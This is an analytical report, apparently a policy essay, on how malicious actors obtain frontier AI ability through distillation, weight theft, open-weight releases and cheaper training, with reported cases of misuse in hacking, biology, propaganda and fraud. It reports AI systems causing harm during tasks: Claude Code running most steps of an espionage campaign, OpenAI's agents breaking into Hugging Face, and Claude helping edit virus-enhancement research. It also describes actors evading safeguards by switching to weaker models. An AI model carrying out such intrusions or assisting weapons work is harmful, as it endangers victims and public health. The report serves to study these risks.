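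According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added.

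Google Threat Intelligence Group reported extraction attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world, not just in China. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

Some developers don't need their own accounts to obtain a model's outputs. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company to collect such transcripts. It also says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, which therefore reached an American company without the customer's knowledge.

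Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the named firms with "high confidence", but outsiders can't check the account data behind that judgement. The main public support for it is a joint advisory by three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory accuses six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's brand abroad). Anthropic named five of the six, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have relied partly on data from the American developers, in which case their advisory is not fully independent evidence.

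The accused firms have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. It also hadn't answered the June accusation when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Moonshot had not publicly responded to an earlier accusation when IIPLA reported on it.

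The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. The foreign ministry rejected Anthropic's report as a distortion of the facts meant to smear China, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. In an earlier statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called distillation widespread in both countries, according to a summary by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Both claims could be true, since a company may distil its own models, but neither explains the false accounts.

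The charge of double standards has some basis. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) noted, and it is fighting music publishers who say that it copied song lyrics to train Claude. This history makes it awkward for Anthropic to defend intellectual property, but the accounts were still fraudulent.

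**Whether a copier is malicious.** The American agencies called the firms' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", which is a judgement about how the firms got the data. A company that lies to get access to Claude so it can sell a cheaper assistant has deceived Anthropic, but it doesn't intend to cause harm with the model it builds. If it neglects safeguards, it is a poorly equipped developer rather than a malicious actor.

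Anthropic makes a more serious claim in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, that foreign laboratories can remove safeguards and feed the abilities they copy into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. This shows that they could do so, but not that they intend to. The case that most suggests intent is Zhipu, which Anthropic says sought hacking skills from American models before releasing its own GLM 5.3, though a firm that wanted to sell security software would want the same skills.

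A copier without harmful intent can still give a capable model to people who do intend harm by publishing the weights, so it matters how much ability the copy gains. Anthropic reports from its research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it has asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible for the campaigns.

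**What the original developer can do.** Until the copier has finished collecting training data, the developer can detect suspicious traffic, demand proof of identity, ban accounts and make the model's answers less useful for training. Claude, for instance, now gives users a summary of its reasoning. These measures have some effect. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's precautions may therefore do little more than move the copying to a competitor. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping such copying. Once the copy exists, the original developer has no technical control over it.

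### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imperfect copy that distillation produces. The stolen model includes abilities that the developer never offered to the public, and the thief needs only the hardware to run it. RAND, an American research institute, says that thieves who have the weights gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

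In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND sorted potential thieves into five classes by what they are able to carry out:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. leading state cyber organisations on routine operations;
5. the most capable of those organisations on an operation of the highest priority.

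Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee but should expect a capable state to succeed. SL3 would therefore keep most fraudsters and terrorists from stealing a developer's weights, but stopping a foreign intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5.

The higher levels are hard to reach because attackers have so many ways in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. SecurityWeek highlighted the study's warning that current security methods probably can't protect future models that have to interact with the internet. Commercial developers can't disconnect their models, because customers reach them over the internet. Some developers also make theft easier than necessary.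 A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though he expected this to become rarer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group observed no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the hacking groups it tracks. It gives a plausible reason: someone who wants a model's abilities can often copy them from its answers through ordinary API access, without breaking in. But the lack of observed attacks is weak evidence about the most capable states, whose operations are the hardest to detect. Theft also becomes more attractive if developers keep their best models from the public, because outsiders then have fewer answers to copy.

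Thieves may steal the methods behind a model as well as its files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same scheme to these methods, which someone can reveal in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. A thief who has only the methods still has to train a model, but may be able to do it with fewer mistakes and fewer chips.

### Training a model from scratch

An actor that trains its own model doesn't need anyone else's weights or answers, so no other developer can refuse it service or detect what it is doing. But so far, only states and large companies have been able to afford to train a model near the frontier.

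OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, while DeepSeek put the cost of training its model at about $5.6 million, according to Music Business Worldwide. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have trained on its data without permission, and if so, part of the model's ability came from OpenAI's spending. The $5.6 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a criminal group would pay to start from nothing. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba found it worthwhile to copy Claude even though it can afford to train its own models.

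A state doesn't have to train a model itself if a company in its territory has done so. Anthropic found that engineers building a case management system for a Chinese municipal police bureau had used what they believed was DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek had forwarded their requests to Claude, so Anthropic could see the work. If DeepSeek had answered with its own model, no foreign provider could have noticed or refused the requests. The remaining controls against such an actor are on the chips and data centres that training requires.

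| Route | Cost to the actor | Ability gained | Remaining points of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model under a false identity, including criminal resale | A subscription, a reseller's fee or a stolen key | The provider's model, limited by its safeguards, until the provider closes the account | Refusals, monitoring, identity checks and bans |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | A free download and hardware; millions of dollars for the attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed | The full ability of the model without refusals, and possibly more in a chosen field | The decision to release; afterwards nothing the developer controls |
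| Distillation | Many accounts or purchased transcripts, a model to train, chips and engineers | Part of the stronger model's ability, in weights the actor keeps | Detection, bans and less useful answers, until the copier has enough data |
| Theft of weights | Anything from an insider's access to a major state operation | The whole model, including abilities withheld from the public | The developer's security before the theft; afterwards only the hardware needed to run the model |
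| Training from scratch | More than $100 million for GPT-4 | Whatever the actor has the chips, data and skill to build | Chips and data centres |

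## How soon frontier ability reaches actors with few resources

Few malicious actors or small developers can spend $100 million on training a model, but the leading developers' advantage over them is temporary. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, and eventually some developer publishes the weights of a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Governments, companies and hospitals have only until then to prepare.

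### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described this process with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, fₕ(i), that depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a performance, p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), that depends on the quality of the training methods. Both functions improve with time. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Training a program to classify 93% of a standard set of pictures correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

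A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, and more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and the richest developers benefit from it too. Suppose a frontier company, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual all lack some ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. After one round of improvements, the frontier company can train a model that has it. The firm needs a second round and the individual a third, but by then the frontier company has gained abilities that neither of them has.

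So the best-funded developers should usually be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues call the time before the ability spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period", in which the leading developer can warn the government and use its stronger model to build defences. To do this, the developer must notice the ability before releasing the model, and Microsoft has admitted that this does not always happen.

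A lead is also worth less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so latecomers have had time to catch up. And a better model does not always protect against a worse one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

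In the basic model, every actor's spending stays constant and actors can use only what they have trained themselves. But the leaders' spending has grown quickly, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to roughly $100 million for GPT-4, which widens their lead. Hosted access, distillation, theft and published weights narrow that lead, and none requires the recipient to pay for a frontier training run.

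### What cheaper training would do by itself

Some estimates put the yearly improvement in training methods for language models at about threefold, others at about sixfold, and the highest at 16-fold to 60-fold. A threefold gain means that the same performance takes a third of the computation a year later. If the yearly gain is g, the cost falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln g years. The table applies this formula to a model that costs $100 million to train today.

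| Yearly gain from better methods | Time until it costs $1 million | The same, if chips also double in value for money every two years | Cost after four months, from better methods alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | $69 million |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | $55 million |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | $40 million |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 years | $26 million |

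Some of the disagreement probably comes from which models people compare. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates how much computation some of the models took to train. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 twenty-one months later with less than a sixth of the computation, which implies that training efficiency rose at least 2.8-fold a year. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and DeepSeek's revised R1, from May 2025, both scored 142, and R1 took about an eighth of the computation. DeepSeek probably already needed less computation, or used other models' answers in training, since it is hard to believe that training methods improved eightfold in three months. A yearly rate based on such pairs will therefore be very high.

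Even at the highest rate, an actor with $1 million would have to wait about a year. It would also need skilled engineers, whom the calculation leaves out.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, it identified the leading open-weight model and the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

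Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the index leaves out the unreleased ones.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag in hacking ability with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model from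 almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI warned against using these results to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking. It also treated the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because there were few of them and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep working through a long task. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

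*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the frontier on a version of the ECI for hacking. This is close to the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it does not show that the gap has grown.

All these lags give the age of the closed model that an open one now equals, not the time open models will take to equal today's best. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on another combined index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on that index. AISI likewise cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

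Frontier ability has since jumped again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to match this result.

### Why release decisions set the pace

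Four months after a developer trains a model for $100 million, training a comparable one costs somewhere between $26 million and $69 million, which is still far too much for a criminal gang. If a developer publishes comparable weights at that point, the gang can download them for free. For actors with few resources, the release decisions of well-funded developers therefore matter more than the falling cost of training.

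On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of such work. Z.ai could have withheld the weights for two years or permanently, and chip prices would have had almost no bearing on that decision.

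Training costs affect how many developers can choose whether to publish a strong model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took less than half as much computation to train as GPT-4. As more companies can afford a strong model, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will publish the weights, an instance of the unilateralist's curse.

Each release can also make the next model cheaper. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another developer could have started from the same point, but would have needed data and skills like Z.ai's.

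### Narrow skills and the cost of running a model

Open models may already have caught up in one skill even when they trail on an average of many tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran independent tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 at building attacks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

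Two tests from November 2026 fit this pattern. In one, the security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and gave seven models the same 100 leads to follow up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and the models worked inside A Security's product.

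The evaluation company Vals tested models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, says a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's 27.

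The lag seems to shrink for short, well-defined hacking tasks, and an attacker who needs only one of them may not have to wait four months. The problem could be worse in biology, since some of the relevant tools are not large general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3. A group that could never train a language model might be able to train a specialised tool of that size, so the figures for open-weight language models may be of little use for predicting when such abilities will spread.

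A strong model still needs more hardware than most people own. GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.ai has published, has 320 billion parameters, the adjustable values that make up the weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. A programmer claims on the blog jyn.dev that almost anyone with some savings can run the model day and night, which is plausible for someone who rents a machine or buys a specialised one. Models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

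Renting is cheap for a single attempt. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models used for comparison. Hardware is a greater obstacle to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once or hide their activity from a cloud company.

### The adaptation buffer

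In 2025, Helen Toner described an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before an ability spreads. Its length depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI uses "preparation time" for much the same interval in hacking. The usefulness of a buffer of four to seven months depends on who has to prepare.

A well-staffed software company can fix many security bugs in that time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Mozilla was one of the few organisations with early access, and the buffer starts later for everyone else.

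A fix protects users only once they have installed it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, partly to protect people who are slow to install it. But the fix itself can reveal the flaw sooner, so attackers can start work as soon as the fix is public. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

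Hospitals and power companies are slower still, because they rely on suppliers for much of their equipment and cannot simply switch it off for an update. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. In the same article, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, takes the opposing view that open models also strengthen defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. But most hospitals don't have AI engineers on staff, as Hugging Face does.

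After AISI's December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. To follow the advice, a hospital might have to disconnect a scanner that doctors use every day. Four months, or even seven, is probably too short to replace such equipment across a health service or a power grid.

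The buffer may be long enough for simpler measures. The centre also recommends removing internet access from systems that do not need it, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. An organisation can start on these before the buffer begins, because they do not depend on knowing which flaw the next model will find. Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new, which suggests that some organisations have had years to follow it and have not.

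A two-week delay like Z.ai's does little to protect systems that take a long time to repair. If a hospital needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment and the ability to attack it spreads in six months, a two-week delay would cut the hospital's exposure from eighteen months to about seventeen and a half.

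## What malicious actors do with capable models

How much a delay in access protects people depends on what malicious actors would do with a capable model if they had it sooner. Developers, especially Anthropic, have published dozens of cases in which spies, criminals and propagandists used their models. These cases show that people with harmful aims found the models useful, but not that the models made the harm greater, since the same people might have managed with a search engine, a hired programmer or a few more weeks.

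### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an actor did with a model and what the same actor would have done without it, and investigators can observe only the first. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous comments by citizens. Anthropic found that the operator had chosen the messages beforehand and often supplied drafts. One person can write 50 short posts in a day, so the model probably saved the operator some hours and made little other difference.

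Anthropic's investigators divide uplift into speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an operation runs, scale is how many victims it reaches, and depth is roughly how far the actor gets with each target, or how difficult a task the actor can manage. Their importance varies by field. A fraudster who can cheat ten times as many people does about ten times the harm. A group that wants to release a pathogen has to succeed only once, and working faster helps little if nobody in the group can do the laboratory work.

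Researchers measure uplift directly by giving comparable people the same task, letting half use a model, and comparing the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, and no ethics board would let the participants finish a real weapon. Testing a model by itself is easier, but it measures only the model's ability, while uplift also depends on what the user could already do. For example, a model that gives a beginner a new skill may only save time for experienced state hackers.

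### Cyber attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. AI CERTs also reports that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. An outsider would need Anthropic's account records or the victims' logs to check the figure.

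The 90% figure, even if correct, measures the model's share of the work, not uplift. If every step takes the same amount of labour and the model does nine steps in ten, the same staff can run up to ten campaigns in the time one used to take. If they also spend as long checking the model's work as they do on their own steps, the maximum is five. In both cases the gain is in scale, because a state service that already employs hackers could have run the same campaign with more people.

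By September 2026 Anthropic had found this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals.

| Operator, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A group whose methods match Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority; the development software for a drone's vision system |
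| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies including an airline and an energy firm; through one supplier, about 200 of its customers | Full control of one victim's cloud systems about three hours after stealing a single credential |
| A Chinese-speaking team, probably in Changsha, with two undergraduates among its members | About 50 organisations | More than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month |
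| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including European parties and media | Access to the internal systems of at least 14; a website for looking up people linked to a political movement by name |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stolen API keys; every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |

The evidence that AI helped is strongest for scale. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and it is hard to see how one hacktivist could have handled 42 targets and built a search engine for the stolen data without help. The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Three hours is fast, but we don't know how long the same crew took before it had AI, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the model.

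The actors also gained some technical depth. The hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it to break into at least four sites. The Changsha team found unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Anthropic nevertheless says that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, which can be consistent with these findings because an attacker can exploit a new flaw in a familiar way.

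More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, and even in the most automated operations people usually chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. In Anthropic's view, the main change is that a campaign now takes less labour and skill, while the likely proceeds stay about the same, so victims who were not worth the effort become worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues predicted this in 2018.

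Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that the difference now is orchestration, meaning how well an actor organises models and tools to work together. About 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, it cannot be used to infer how many of the world's cyberattacks involve AI, and it probably under-represents the most careful attackers.

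The best controlled measurement comes from AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the newer version would do at least this much better almost one time in five even if the two were equally good.

No human hacker worked alongside the model, so a skilled person using it could presumably do better. But there were also no active defenders, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on well-guarded companies. GPT-6 Astra's success against a better-defended network in AISI's December test partly fills that gap. Its safeguards were off in that test, as they would be for someone who had stolen the weights but not for an ordinary customer.

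Most attackers have not had models as capable as Mythos. The operators in Anthropic's September cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so their results show what attackers could do with less capable models. AISI's tests indicate what attackers may be able to do once models like Mythos spread.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, as Fadilpašić reported in *'Act now'* (2026). The alliance called on whole organisations and society at large to respond. If anything, its focus on specialised models was too narrow, because Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had completed AISI's simulated attack two months earlier.

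### Biological and chemical weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without. The only split of 153 people that fits these percentages is 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one fewer person completed the sequence in the group with models.

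So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

Success at single tasks was more common and therefore more informative. The researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The uncertainty grows when tasks follow one another. If success at each of three independent tasks becomes 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all three rises 2.7-fold. At the lower end of the interval, that chance would fall by 60%. At the upper end, it would rise 18-fold, provided that the original chances were low enough to allow it.

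More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the sequence, with or without a model. This suggests practical skill was a serious obstacle and that the models of mid-2025 did not remove it. But those models are now much less capable than the best current ones. Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer say this about its current models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

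The trial also bears on only one of the two dangers that Anthropic distinguishes in its 2026 system cards, which report on the testing of new models. One is that a model will give people with little training the practical help they need to make known weapons, about which much of the knowledge already exists. The other is that a model will help an expert team create a novel weapon worse than any existing agent, perhaps with no treatment available. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, so a model can evidently help experts significantly while remaining below that threshold. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

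The real cases Anthropic has published all involve experts. Its September report describes five, including the orthopoxvirus grant application and the two toxin researchers. In another, from May 2026, its biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented them as civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute.

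Anthropic connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later began using more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude eventually helped edit some of the results, in texts that described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

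The bird flu case gives the clearest estimate of uplift. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that those models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. The research group probably had samples of the virus already. A trained virologist with samples and a laboratory has much less to gain from a weak model than a novice, although a stronger model might have helped more.

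Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries because it was uncertain of their intent. The same studies could lead to vaccines or early warning of a natural pandemic. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

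On this evidence, none of the five is clearly a malicious actor. All five hid their locations, but a scientist in a country Anthropic doesn't serve has to do that to use Claude, whatever the research is for. A provider that waits for proof of harmful intent will mostly catch amateurs because, as Anthropic points out, people who openly state such intent are often not very sophisticated.

### Influence, surveillance and fraud

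Models make propaganda easy to produce, but that doesn't guarantee people will read it. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, yet most of the articles drew little response from real people. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which rates the reach of influence operations from one to six.

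An operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it had a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write scripts, posts and staff contracts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast the pro-Russian material every day. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. Its investigators also gave Anthropic the tip that started the inquiry and independently confirmed who was involved. Claude reduced the staff needed to fill the airtime, but the station had been on air for years before the operator had Claude, so its audience did not come from the model.

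Models are probably better at persuading people than at reaching them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is better evidence of uplift than any count of articles, because it compares the model with the skilled people a campaign could otherwise hire. But people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, while a propagandist has to get strangers to listen.

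One operation avoided that problem by impersonating someone its targets already knew. Anthropic linked it to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Whether any of them changed their minds is unknown.

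One surveillance case allows a rough before-and-after comparison. A Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, it is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's earlier output and the quality of the new investigations are unknown, so one can't calculate the uplift, but the assistant clearly saves a lot of labour.

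Anthropic gives more detail about an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, run by someone who was aligned with the Chinese government and knew no Arabic. The operator used Claude to turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles of people who might become informants, for example because they were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted approaches in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation.

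The amount of uplift here depends on who counts as the actor. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The model let the contractor recruit people in Arabic without speaking it. The Chinese state could have employed an Arabic speaker, so the model saved it only time and money.

Fraud poses a similar difficulty. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details their developers had left inside, and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with an interactive map of the cardholders' addresses. Criminals sold stolen cards online long before they had language models, so the models probably help by reducing the number of people needed to run such a business. A ransomware seller Anthropic described in August 2025 looks more like a case of new ability, since he had only basic coding skills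 and used AI to generate the software he sold. But he could also have bought ransomware from another criminal and resold it.

### Conventional weapons and terrorism

Safety tests for AI models have focused on biological, chemical and cyber threats. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should treat conventional attacks as about equally important, and the cases from 2026 give this view some support.

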